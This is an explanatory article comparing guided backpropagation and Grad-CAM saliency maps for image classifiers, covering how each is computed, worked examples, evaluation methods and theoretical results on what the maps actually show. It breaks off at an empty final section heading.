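# Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM: what each saliency map highlights, and which one helps people more

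## Saliency maps and how people judge them

Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM are two methods for explaining how a neural network classified an image. Each produces a saliency map, which scores each pixel or region of the image by its supposed importance to the model's output. If a classifier labels a photograph "tiger cat", the brightest or reddest areas of the map are the ones that supposedly mattered most to that label. Developers use these maps to look for mistakes in a model, and many researchers hope they will also help users decide when to rely on the model.

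Guided backpropagation (2014) and Grad-CAM (2016) are old by the standards of the field, and both are widely used. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) counted roughly 6,000 citations of the guided backpropagation paper and 23,500 of the Grad-CAM paper. Guided backpropagation produces a fine drawing, mostly of edges, while Grad-CAM lays a blurry coloured patch over part of the image. Judging which is better takes some care, because "better" has several meanings and experimenters have tested different ones.

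### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional network (CNN) is an image model built from layers of small filters that slide over the image. A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights, perhaps three cells wide and three high, and deep enough to span all three grids. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. It then applies a ReLU, the function that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

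response = max(0, sum of weight × input)

A feature map is the grid of responses that one filter gives across the image. A layer with 96 filters produces 96 feature maps, and each filter in the next layer slides over all 96 at once. Training adjusts the filters' weights until the network labels its training images well. After training, filters in early layers respond to simple, general patterns, while those in later layers respond to more specific things, such as parts of objects.

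The grids shrink along the way because some layers move their filters two or more cells at a time. Many networks also use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), which introduced guided backpropagation, describes a twelve-layer network that takes in 224 × 224 pixels. Its first layer moves four pixels at a time and three later layers move two cells at a time, so the final feature maps have only 6 × 6 cells. Neighbouring cells in these maps are 32 pixels apart in the photograph. The deep layers therefore carry a lot of information about what is in the picture but only a rough indication of where it is. Many networks then finish with fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every cell, and even the rough layout is lost.

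The network gives each class a number, called the class score or logit. A final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Saliency methods usually start from the score, since the probability of "cat" can rise just because the score for "dog" has fallen.

### The plain gradient map and its noise

How should one score a pixel's importance? Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a case where the answer is easy. Suppose the class score S were just a weighted sum of the pixels in the image I:

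S(I) = w · I + b

If the class score S were a linear function of the image I, the size of each weight would measure how much its pixel counts. A CNN is far from linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient, ∂S/∂I. This plain gradient is the rate at which the class score changes with each pixel. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the "cat" score by 0.02, the gradient at that pixel is 2.

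Ordinary backpropagation finds all these rates in a single backward pass. It starts at the class score and works back layer by layer. At each ReLU, the signal continues only if the unit's input was positive when the network processed the image. Networks already use this procedure in training to adjust their weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the pass continues to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues then ignored the signs and kept the largest of each pixel's three colour values.

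The resulting map highlights the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. It doesn't necessarily show which pixels caused the decision, because a feature can matter a lot even if small changes to it have no effect once the score has levelled off. For example, slightly sharper whiskers may not raise the score of an image that already clearly shows a cat. The maps still contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition and got an error rate of 46.4% without training the network on boxes. The winner, which was trained on boxes, got 29.9%. Simonyan and colleagues' result was partly due to a colour-segmentation step that filled in the rest of the object.

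Plain gradient maps, though, look noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) show one for a photograph of a gazelle, with bright specks scattered across the picture and only a loose match to the animal. The network may really depend on those scattered pixels, they write, or the effect of important features may have levelled off, so that unimportant ones dominate the map. They suggest a third explanation, that the gradient changes sharply even between images that a human could not tell apart. They made many copies of an image, added a little random noise to each, and averaged the maps. The average looked cleaner, but they could judge it only by eye, since nobody knows what the correct map is.

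Later work suggests that much of the noise comes from the network's architecture. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much fine-grained speckle gradients contain at each layer and found that it jumps at max-pooling steps. In the backward pass, max-pooling sends the signal only to the cell that had the largest response, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced the speckle. An untrained network showed a similar pattern, so the network probably didn't learn that part of the noise. When Muzellec and colleagues filtered the speckle out, the gradient still predicted small changes in the score almost as well as before. However, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as uncertain whether the noise comes from the model or from the method.

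Guided backpropagation was designed to give sharper pictures than the plain gradient and the deconvnet, and to work in networks without max-pooling, where the deconvnet broke down. The deconvnet, an earlier method from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), drops negative signals during the backward pass, regardless of which units were active in the forward pass. Grad-CAM was designed to mark the region that supports a particular class, in nearly any CNN and without rebuilding or retraining it.

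### What "good" can mean

Those aims point to different ideas of quality. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) say that a good visual explanation should show fine detail and be class-discriminative, which means that the map changes with the class asked about and marks that class's object.

Smilkov and colleagues use a photograph of a monkey and a spoon as a test case for class discrimination. The map should highlight the monkey when the class is "monkey" and the spoon when it is "spoon". A map that passes this test may still lack detail. A soft blob over a cat shows where the evidence is, but Selvaraju and colleagues point out that it leaves unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" over another kind of cat. A map detailed enough to show the stripes would help explain that choice.

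A map can be sharp and class-discriminative and still be wrong about the model. A program could find monkeys and spoons by itself and neatly outline whichever was requested, without ever consulting the classifier. Its maps would explain nothing about the classifier because they would lack faithfulness, which is how far a map reflects what the model computed, whether or not people find it clear. Selvaraju and colleagues think there is a trade-off between faithfulness and readability, since the only completely faithful explanation would be a description of the entire network, which no one could take in. That seems right at the extreme, but a hard-to-read map isn't necessarily faithful, as the checkerboards from max-pooling show.

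Faithfulness is also the hardest of these properties to check, because there is no known correct map to compare against. A common substitute is the occlusion test, in which researchers slide a grey square across the image, record how far the class score falls at each position, and compare the result with the saliency map. However, *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün et al., 2016) found that the colour of the square affects which regions appear important. A plain square also adds edges to the image, and CNNs are very sensitive to edges.

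### Ways of judging a map

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) introduced the terms the field usually uses for evaluating explanations. Application-grounded tests give explanations to people doing a real job, human-grounded tests use simplified tasks, and functionally grounded tests compute a score without involving people. For saliency maps, it helps to divide the tests that involve people further, as Kares and colleagues do, into subjective measures, which record what people report feeling, and measures of ability, which record what they can get right.

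In the simplest ability test, the experimenter takes a photograph that contains two kinds of object, makes a map for one of them, and asks people which one the map depicts. This tests very little besides class discrimination, so the made-up monkey-and-spoon program would pass easily.

In a more demanding task, people see maps from two networks that gave the same correct label and say which network seems more reliable. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as a test of trust, but it belongs with the measures of ability because it has a right answer: the network that is more accurate on a standard set of images. However, people may simply choose the tidier map. If better networks happen to produce tidier maps, those people will be right without having understood anything about either network.

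Predicting the model's behaviour comes closest to what most people mean by understanding it. In the standard test, called forward simulation, a person sees an input with its explanation and predicts the model's output. In variants, people estimate the percentage of images in a class that the model gets right, or pick out which new images it will misclassify. With images, however, people can answer correctly without using the map. Someone who sees a clear photograph of a goldfish, for example, may guess that the classifier will recognise it too.

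Questionnaires can also measure satisfaction, meaning whether people feel that they understand the system and like the explanation, and trust, meaning whether they would be willing to depend on the system. Both matter if you want anyone to use the tool, but a high rating isn't a success in itself, since trusting a bad model is harmful. High ratings may also be easy to get. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) cites a small earlier study in which placebo explanations raised perceived trust and understanding about as much as real ones.

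Computed metrics need no participants, so a researcher can run them on thousands of images overnight. Deletion blacks out pixels in order of their supposed importance and tracks how quickly the model's probability for the class drops. Insertion does the reverse, adding the important pixels first to a blurred or blank image. Both are meant to measure faithfulness. Localisation metrics measure how much of the map falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Robustness metrics measure how much the map changes when the image changes slightly, and complexity metrics measure how concentrated the map is. Metrics meant to measure the same property can disagree. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that stability is perhaps the only quality such metrics can establish.

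These measures can rank the same maps differently. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) recalls a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Suppose it classifies a husky in snow as a wolf, and we have two maps of that decision, a crisp outline of the dog and a smudge over the snow. The outline looks better and may well win on satisfaction. It shows people which object to look at, and it scores well on localisation because it falls inside the box around the dog. But it doesn't help them predict that the model will classify the next husky in snow as a wolf. The smudge scores badly on localisation and gives no hint of any animal, yet it is the faithful map, and a person who saw a few like it could guess what the model would do with a wolf on grass. The smudge would also score better on deletion, because blacking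 out the snow lowers the "wolf" probability, while blacking out the dog may barely change it.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that the three kinds of measure can diverge. In the study, 200 people predicted the output of a simulated classifier of line graphs from highlighted stretches of each graph. Because the researchers had built the classifier, they could set exactly how far the highlights overlapped with the stretch that decided the answer. People predicted worse at 70% overlap than at 100%, but not detectably worse at 55% than at 70%. Their ratings tracked their ability to predict the classifier only when the highlights were fully correct. The highlights came from neither guided backpropagation nor Grad-CAM, and results may differ for photographs, but the study is a reason to be wary of ratings in particular, because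 a user with an unfamiliar map cannot tell whether it is fully correct.

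## How guided backpropagation works and what it highlights

### A network without pooling

Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in a paper that was mostly about which parts of a CNN are necessary. They suspected that max-pooling wasn't, so they replaced the pooling layers with convolutional layers that move two cells at a time. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this lowered the error rate of their best design from 9.74% to 9.08%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, their network did about as well as a famous earlier one that had six times as many weights.

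The obvious tool for seeing what the new network had learned was the deconvnet. It starts from one unit deep in the network, sets every other unit in that layer to zero, and runs the signal backwards to the pixels. The result is meant to show the pattern that activated the unit. To pass back through a max-pooling layer, the deconvnet needs the position of the largest response in each neighbourhood, so it records these positions, called switches, during the forward pass.

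Because the deconvnet ignores which units were active, its picture depends on the particular photograph only through the switches. A network without pooling has no switches, so the deconvnet produces the same picture for a given unit whatever the photograph.

Springenberg and colleagues first saw this as a chance to draw what a unit responds to without choosing a photograph. This worked for the first three layers, but for higher layers the deconvnet produced no sharp, recognisable structure. They explained that a unit in an early layer responds to roughly one pattern, while a deep unit responds to many versions of the same thing, which no single picture can represent. A useful picture of a deep unit therefore has to start from a particular photograph. Ordinary backpropagation already depends on the photograph, which determines which ReLUs are active, so they combined it with the deconvnet.

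To compare the methods fairly, Springenberg and colleagues added max-pooling to their trained network, which restored the switches the deconvnet relies on. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. They acknowledged that adding the pooling after training may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they also tried a network that had used max-pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation still gave the cleaner pictures. Two years later, Grün and colleagues agreed that it was the sharpest method of its kind.

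All of these comparisons were by eye, and nobody was yet checking whether the maps were faithful to the network. Springenberg and colleagues also aimed only to show the pattern in a photograph that activates a chosen unit. That unit can be the one that holds a class score, but explaining why the network preferred one class to another requires much more than showing what activates it.

### The rule at each ReLU

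Plain backpropagation, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation differ mainly in what they do at a ReLU. Let z be the number that entered the ReLU during the forward pass. Let R be the signal that reaches the ReLU from above during the backward pass, and T the signal that continues to the layer below. The rules are:

Plain backpropagation: T = R if z > 0, otherwise T = 0

Deconvnet: T = R if R > 0, otherwise T = 0

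Guided backpropagation: T = R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise T = 0

Under plain backpropagation, R is the rate at which the class score would change if this unit's output rose. An inactive unit stays at zero after any small change to its input, so the change can't affect the score, and calculus requires the signal to stop there.

A negative R means that a rise in the unit's output would lower the class score. The deconvnet blocks negative signals but passes positive ones through both active and inactive units. Guided backpropagation passes a signal only through units that were active and that push the score up. Between ReLUs, all three methods multiply the signal by the layer's weights.

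The method is easy to program. In Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.guided_backprop*, one line sets the signal to zero wherever the ReLU's input was negative, and another sets negative signals to zero. Because of the second line, the output is no longer a gradient. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and call it an "imputed" version of one. A plain gradient of 2 at a pixel predicts how the score will change if the pixel changes slightly, which anyone can check, but a guided value of 2 doesn't give such a prediction.

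Joshi and Guerzhoy (2023), in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the clearest defence of dropping the negative signals. A pixel can raise the class score by strengthening a feature that supports the class or by weakening a feature that counts against it. In the second case, they say, the pixel is evidence that something is absent. Far more features are absent from any photograph than present in it, so a map that included all this evidence would be cluttered. Under the guided rule, a pixel stands out only if a chain of active units connects it to the score and every link in the chain is positive. Few pixels meet that condition, so most of the map is black.

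Guided backpropagation is a sensible way to get a readable picture of what is in the photograph, but a much worse way to explain a choice between classes, because such choices often depend on evidence against the alternatives. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, calls the inability to show negative influence a clear drawback of both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation.

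### A worked example

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how much the rule can hide. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, three hidden units and two classes:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h3 = ReLU(2·x2 − x1)

class A = 2·h1 + h2 − h3

class B = h1 − 2·h3

For the input (1, 2), h1 and h3 are both 3. The sum inside h2 is −1, so h2 is inactive and outputs 0. Class A scores 6 + 0 − 3 = 3 and class B scores 3 − 6 = −3, so the predicted class is A.

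The backward pass for A starts with A's weights on the hidden units, which are 2, 1 and −1. Plain backpropagation blocks the signal at h2 and keeps the other two. x1 has weight 1 in h1 and −1 in h3, so its gradient is 2·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 3. x2 has weight 1 in h1 and 2 in h3, so its gradient is 2·1 + (−1)·2 = 0. The deconvnet keeps the signal at h2 and blocks the negative one at h3. Guided backpropagation blocks both, so only the signal through h1 remains.

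| Class and method | Signal passed through h1, h2, h3 | Map for x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, plain gradient | 2, 0, −1 | 3, 0 |
| A, deconvnet | 2, 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| A, guided backpropagation | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| B, plain gradient | 1, 0, −2 | 3, −3 |
| B, deconvnet | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| B, guided backpropagation | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

We can check these maps by raising x2 from 2 to 2.1. The score for A stays at 3, and the score for B falls from −3 to −3.3. The plain gradient matches both results. The guided map for A shows x2 as equally important to x1, although a small change in x2 doesn't change A's score. The guided map for B gives x2 a positive value, although raising x2 lowers B's score.

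Programs usually scale a saliency map to a fixed range of brightness before showing it. After scaling, (2, 2) and (1, 1) are the same picture, so a user would see no difference between the maps for A and B. But near this input, A equals 3·x1 and B equals 3·x1 − 3·x2, so A's lead over B is 3·x2. The network's choice between the classes therefore depends on x2 alone, since x1 raises both scores equally. The guided rule discarded the signals that held this information, which came through h3, a unit that counts against both classes but twice as heavily against B.

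Subtracting one guided map from the other doesn't recover the lost information. The maps differ by (1, 1), while the true gradient of A's lead is (0, 3). Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie* that the extra ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear. As a result, adding or subtracting guided maps for different classes doesn't give a meaningful map.

A and B match exactly here because only one hidden unit is left in both backward passes. A real network has many units, and each class gives them different positive weights, so its guided maps could differ a lot between classes, but in practice they differ very little.

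### Why the maps look like drawings

The last step of the backward pass, from the first layer's feature maps to the pixels, explains most of what people see in a guided map. Each first-layer unit that still has a signal adds a copy of its filter to the map at the unit's position in the image, scaled by the strength of its signal.

Under the guided rule, only active units contribute. A filter is active where the image patch beneath it resembles the filter's pattern, so the backward pass places copies of that pattern where the image already resembles it. Early filters in a trained network mostly respond to edges. A filter for vertical edges is active along the sides of a lamp post, so the map shows vertical edges there. Fur, feathers and brickwork consist of many small edges, so they appear as texture. A clear sky activates few of these filters and stays blank.

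The class affects the map only through the strength of the signals. Suppose a photograph contains a cat and a dog, and we ask for the "cat" map. The dog would disappear only if the signals at its edges were close to zero. An edge on the dog's ear feeds many general-purpose units in higher layers, some of which support "cat" and some of which count against it. In the plain gradient, these contributions can cancel. The guided rule removes the negative ones at every layer, so nothing cancels the positive ones, and the map for "cat" tends to show both animals.

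This makes it easy to read too much into guided maps. Joshi and Guerzhoy trained a CNN to detect which way up a photograph should be, and used guided backpropagation to look for the cues it relied on. On correctly classified photographs, the maps traced the outlines of a light fixture, some birds and some people. In one upside-down photograph that the network had labelled upright, the map traced a wine glass. They suggested that the network had mistaken the glass for a light fixture, though they acknowledge that such interpretations are speculative. The explanation is plausible, but a wine glass has strong, clean edges, so it would probably show up in the map whatever the network had based its answer on. Painting out the glass and running the network again would have been a better test.

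A crisp outline can also mislead people into thinking that the network recognised an object by its shape when it didn't. Sixt and colleagues point to earlier research which found that CNNs often rely on texture more than shape. For example, a network may label a cat-shaped figure with elephant skin "elephant". Guided backpropagation and related methods, however, tend to highlight contours.

### The image-recovery theorem

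The argument so far suggests that a guided map is mostly a redrawing of the photograph. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved a version of this for the simple case of an untrained network with random weights. If a map of such a network shows a recognisable cat, the cat must have come from the photograph, since the network has learned nothing about cats.

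Their network has three layers: the image, one convolutional layer of N filters with a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. The filters slide over small patches of the image. Write y for a patch, w for a filter and V for the weight that connects the filter's response at that patch to the score of the chosen class. The guided map is then, up to a scaling factor,

map = sum over patches and filters of max(0, V) × w, counting only filters with w · y > 0

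where each term goes back to the place its patch came from. The theorem states that if N is large enough, the map for every class is approximately the input image:

map(x) ≈ x

The proof mostly relies on averaging. With many filters, the sum at each patch is close to N times the average term. The weights V and w are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. If the weights have standard deviation c, the average of max(0, V) is c/√(2π), or about 0.4c. This average is positive and the same for every class, so the approximation no longer depends on the class.

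This leaves the average of the active filters. Random filters point in all directions, and the active ones are the half that point partly towards the patch. Their components perpendicular to the patch cancel when we average them, so the average points in the same direction as the patch. It equals (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖, where y is the patch. Guided backpropagation therefore returns a rescaled copy of each patch, and the overlapping copies add up to the picture.

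The proof assumes that there are many filters and that their weights are independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centred on zero. Its last step also ignores the borders of the image and treats all patches as having the same length (roughly, the same overall intensity). Real photographs have bright and dark patches, so their patch lengths differ. Without the equal-length assumption, the map would still be a copy of the image, but with faint patches strengthened relative to strong ones.

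This result requires both conditions in the guided rule. Without the backward ReLU, the rule becomes the plain gradient. V is then negative as often as positive, so its average is zero and the copies of the patch cancel. Without the condition that the unit was active, the rule becomes the deconvnet, which averages over all filters instead of only the half that have a positive dot product with the patch. That average is also zero. A companion theorem by Nie and colleagues shows that both methods give approximately random noise in this network.

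Small filters, or local connections, matter because the number of filters needed to recover the image grows with the size of each filter. For filters covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that roughly a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, every unit takes in the whole image, about 150,000 numbers at 224 × 224 pixels, so recovering the image would take an enormous number of units.

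Their experiments with random networks fit the theory well. They tested a random CNN with 256 filters and a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units on a photograph of a tabby cat. Of the six maps from the three methods, only the one from guided backpropagation on the CNN was recognisable. They then shrank the photograph to 64 × 64 pixels and gave the fully connected network 70,000 hidden units, but its map was still worse than that of a CNN with 64 filters.

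The theory also explains why the deconvnet needed max-pooling. Active units have positive outputs and inactive ones output zero, so the largest response in a neighbourhood usually comes from an active unit. Sending the signal back only to that unit has much the same effect as requiring units to be active, the condition missing from the deconvnet's rule. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to their random CNN, the deconvnet produced a recognisable cat instead of noise. Max-pooling is an imperfect substitute for the missing condition, which may explain the odd texture in deconvnet pictures. The deconvnet pictures that had impressed people may therefore also have been largely copies of the photograph.

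### What training changes

The theorem doesn't apply directly to trained networks, which are the ones people want to explain, because their weights are no longer independent draws from a Gaussian. Nie and colleagues extend the argument to trained networks in two steps, and I find one much stronger than the other.

After training, the convolutional filters no longer point in all directions. Those in the first layer mostly match edges, so a patch without an edge activates few of them and drops out of the guided backpropagation map. Later layers remove more patches in the same way. The map is therefore a partial copy of the photograph, and which patches remain does not depend on the class.

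The argument about the fully connected layers is weaker. Nie and colleagues looked at two randomly chosen units in the first such layer of VGG-16, a sixteen-layer CNN, and found that their weights had almost the same distribution. They conclude that every unit in the layer would produce nearly the same guided map, so how a class combines the units makes no difference. But two units can have the same distribution of weights and apply them to quite different features. The claim therefore needs experimental support, and they provide a good amount of it.

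One experiment measured the distance between maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. In both a random and a trained VGG-16, the average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. In the trained network, guided maps changed slightly less between classes than deconvnet maps.

They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly to fool the network, which then labelled it "busby" (a tall fur hat). The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided map hardly changed. We would expect this if the guided map is a copy of the photograph, because the photograph had hardly changed either.

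In the most informative experiment, Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the guided map. Once they had loaded the weights up to the start of the last group of convolutional layers, loading the rest made almost no difference, even though the rest included the fully connected layers, which turn the network's features into a choice of class.

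Randomising a single layer while keeping the others trained showed that the early layers mattered most. A random first layer blurred the map. With a random middle layer, the map stayed sharp but the background reappeared, and a random layer near the end of the convolutional part had little visible effect. Randomisation tests by other researchers are consistent with this.

Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class on 200 ImageNet photographs, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. For most of the methods with altered backward rules, a group that includes guided backpropagation, the score was very close to 1. They suggest that people took so long to notice how similar the maps were because the standard collections of photographs mostly show one kind of object per image. If a picture contains only a cat, a map that shows everything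 in the picture looks like a good explanation of "cat".

Guided maps carry some information about which parts of a photograph the model's trained convolutional layers respond to. Nie and colleagues compared the maps with the output of a simple edge detector, which subtracts each pixel's left-hand neighbour from it. The results looked alike at first glance, but the guided maps left out some of the background that the edge detector kept, because the trained layers affect which edges appear in the map.

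This may also explain why more accurate networks produced more sharply focused guided maps in a comparison by Grün and colleagues. They tested four networks, with error rates from 41.8% down to 23.4%, on photographs of a wombat and a space shuttle. Two photographs are very little evidence, but if the pattern holds more widely, a guided map could give some indication of how well a network has learned its features, while showing almost nothing about why it chose a particular class.

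### Networks without ReLUs

Everything above depends on the ReLU. Nie and colleagues point out that in a purely linear network, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reduce to the plain gradient, because there are no ReLUs where their special rules could apply. This dependence matters more now than it did in 2014, since many newer networks use smoother functions. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) calls smooth activations the design norm in modern architectures. Among the networks it tests, the vision transformers ViT-Base and DeiT3 use GELU, while EVA-02 and EfficientNet use SiLU, also known as Swish. EfficientNet is a CNN, so the problem affects some CNNs as well as transformers.

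*DAVE* (2026), which proposes a saliency method for vision transformers, writes these functions in a form that makes the difference easy to see. Each one multiplies its input z by a gate:

ReLU(z) = z × (1 if z > 0, otherwise 0)

GELU(z) = z × Φ(z)

SiLU(z) = z × 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The ReLU's gate is either open or shut, so a unit is either active or inactive, but the other gates open gradually. At z = −1, for instance, GELU's gate is about 16% open and its output is about −0.16.

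The slope of GELU at that point is about −0.08, so a positive signal that passes backwards through the unit comes out negative. A guided rule could remove negative signals either before or after this step. The order doesn't matter with a ReLU, because its slope is always 0 or 1 and never changes a signal's sign. But the two orders give different maps with GELU, and the original rule doesn't determine which is right.

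*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the exact slope in the backward pass with a soft gate, Φ(z/τ), so units just below the threshold still contribute a little. A larger τ makes the gate open more gradually. The gate resembles a softened version of the guided rule's condition that a unit was active, but it doesn't remove negative signals, so this is a different method from guided backpropagation.

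Software can hide the problem. Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch, has a guided backpropagation function that searches the model for ReLU modules and changes the backward rule at each one. If the model contains only GELUs, the search finds nothing and, going by the code, the function returns the plain gradient under the name of guided backpropagation. The function also misses ReLUs written as function calls instead of modules, which Captum's documentation warns about. In a network such as MobileNetV4, which mixes ReLU stages with smooth attention blocks, the function would change the backward rule only in the ReLU stages.

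Vision transformers would pose problems for guided backpropagation even if they used ReLUs. They cut the image into patches and combine information across them through attention, which computes from the image how much weight to give each patch when updating another. They also repeatedly rescale their features through layer normalisation. Neither step contains a ReLU, so negative signals would pass through both.

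Most backward rules for transformers start from another family of methods, layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the units of each layer so that the total stays the same. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that attention and layer normalisation break this property because both depend on the input. *HiLRP* (2026) deals with this by giving each kind of step its own rule. It treats the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants during the backward pass, and passes relevance through GELU unchanged.

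*DEX-AR* (2026) is a more recent method that also discards negative gradients, in this case at the attention weights of models that take in images and produce text. This raised the overlap score of its maps from 24.54 to 33.05 on the model LLaVA. The gain was about 2 points on Florence-2 and only 0.65 on PaliGemma. The overlap score measures localisation, so these gains don't show whether the maps became more faithful.

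## How Grad-CAM works and what it highlights

### From the class score to a heatmap

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, carries its signal back only as far as a late convolutional layer, where each feature map responds to something fairly specific, such as part of an animal. It gives each map a weight for the chosen class and adds up the weighted maps. Guided backpropagation carries its signal back to the pixels, and the early filters turn it into edges.

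The user starts by choosing a class and a convolutional layer, usually the last one. The network processes the photograph, and the program stores the layer's feature maps. Let Aₖ be feature map number k, with the response Aₖ(i, j) in row i and column j, and let S be the score of the chosen class. Ordinary backpropagation from S to this layer gives ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j), the rate at which the score changes with the response in each cell. Grad-CAM averages these rates over the Z cells of a feature map to get a single weight for that map:

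αₖ = (1/Z) × sum over all cells (i, j) of ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

A positive weight means that, averaged over the grid, a stronger response in that feature map would raise the class score. Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results and applies a ReLU:

heatmap = ReLU(sum over k of αₖ × Aₖ)

The heatmap has as many cells as one feature map. The program enlarges it to the size of the photograph by blending neighbouring cells, scales its values to between 0 and 1, and overlays them on the photograph as colours, usually with red for the highest values.

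Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, whereas an occlusion test needs a new forward pass for every position of the grey square. Grad-CAM can start from any output with a gradient, not just a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues also used words in a caption and answers to questions about an image. When they asked a model what colour a fire hydrant was, the heatmap for "red" covered the red lower part, the one for "yellow" covered the yellow cap, and the one for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

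Not all programs called Grad-CAM follow these steps. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2022) reports that some start from the probability after softmax instead of the score, and that others drop negative gradients before averaging.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has only two feature maps, each with two rows and two columns. One responds to cats and the other to dogs. In a photograph with a cat at the top left and a dog at the bottom right, the responses are as follows, with the top row first:

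cat map = [[4, 0], [0, 0]]

dog map = [[0, 0], [0, 2]]

Suppose the averaged gradients for the class "cat" are 0.5 for the cat map and −0.25 for the dog map. For the class "dog", they are −0.25 for the cat map and 0.5 for the dog map.

| Class | Weights on cat map and dog map | Weighted sum | Heatmap after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5, −0.25 | [[2, 0], [0, −0.5]] | [[2, 0], [0, 0]] |
| Dog | −0.25, 0.5 | [[−1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[0, 0], [0, 1]] |

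Both rows of the table use the same photograph, so the feature maps are the same. Only the weights differ, which shifts the highlighted region from the cat to the dog.

The heatmap for "cat" peaks at 2 and the one for "dog" at 1, but scaling brings both peaks to 1, so they look equally strong. A Grad-CAM heatmap shows where the support for a class lies, but not how much support there is. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues took a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat and altered it imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" one of about 10⁻²⁰. The heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness, and it does suggest that the late feature maps still carried information about both animals. But a user who saw only the "boxer" heatmap could not tell that the network had given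 "boxer" almost no probability.

### Class activation mapping as a special case

Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues designed for networks with a particular ending. These networks average each of the last feature maps into a single number, Fₖ, and feed the averages into a linear classifier:

Fₖ = (1/Z) × sum over all cells (i, j) of Aₖ(i, j)

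S = sum over k of wₖ × Fₖ

CAM reuses the classifier's weights and draws the sum of wₖ × Aₖ. In the same network, Grad-CAM weights each map by αₖ, the average rate at which the score changes with the map's cells. Raising Aₖ(i, j) by 1 raises the average Fₖ by 1/Z and the score by wₖ/Z. This rate is the same in every cell of the map, so αₖ = wₖ/Z. Before the final ReLU, the two heatmaps differ only by the constant factor Z, which disappears when the program scales them.

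The cat and dog example can be treated as a network of this kind. With four cells, gradients of 0.5 and −0.25 correspond to classifier weights of 2 and −1. The cat map averages 1 and the dog map 0.5, so the score for "cat" is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The cells of the weighted sum also add up to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. For "dog", both calculations give 0. In a network with this ending, each cell of the sum equals that cell's contribution to the class score, apart from any constant the classifier adds, so the sum is about as faithful as a heatmap at this layer can be.

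Many well-known networks end this way, including ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets (Draelos and Carin, 2020, *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*). VGG-16 doesn't, because it has fully connected layers after its convolutional ones. To use CAM on it, researchers have to replace those layers and retrain the network. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, this raised the share of wrong labels from 30.38% to 33.40%. Grad-CAM works on VGG-16 without changing or retraining it.

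Grad-CAM and CAM located objects about equally well. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of each heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. For the network's top answer, the localisation error was 56.51% with Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and 57.20% with CAM on the retrained VGG-16. When five answers were allowed, CAM's error was slightly lower, at 45.14% against Grad-CAM's 46.41%. Wrong labels and misplaced boxes both count as errors, so Grad-CAM's small lead on the top answer may come from the unmodified network's better labels.

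### The coarse grid and the choice of layer

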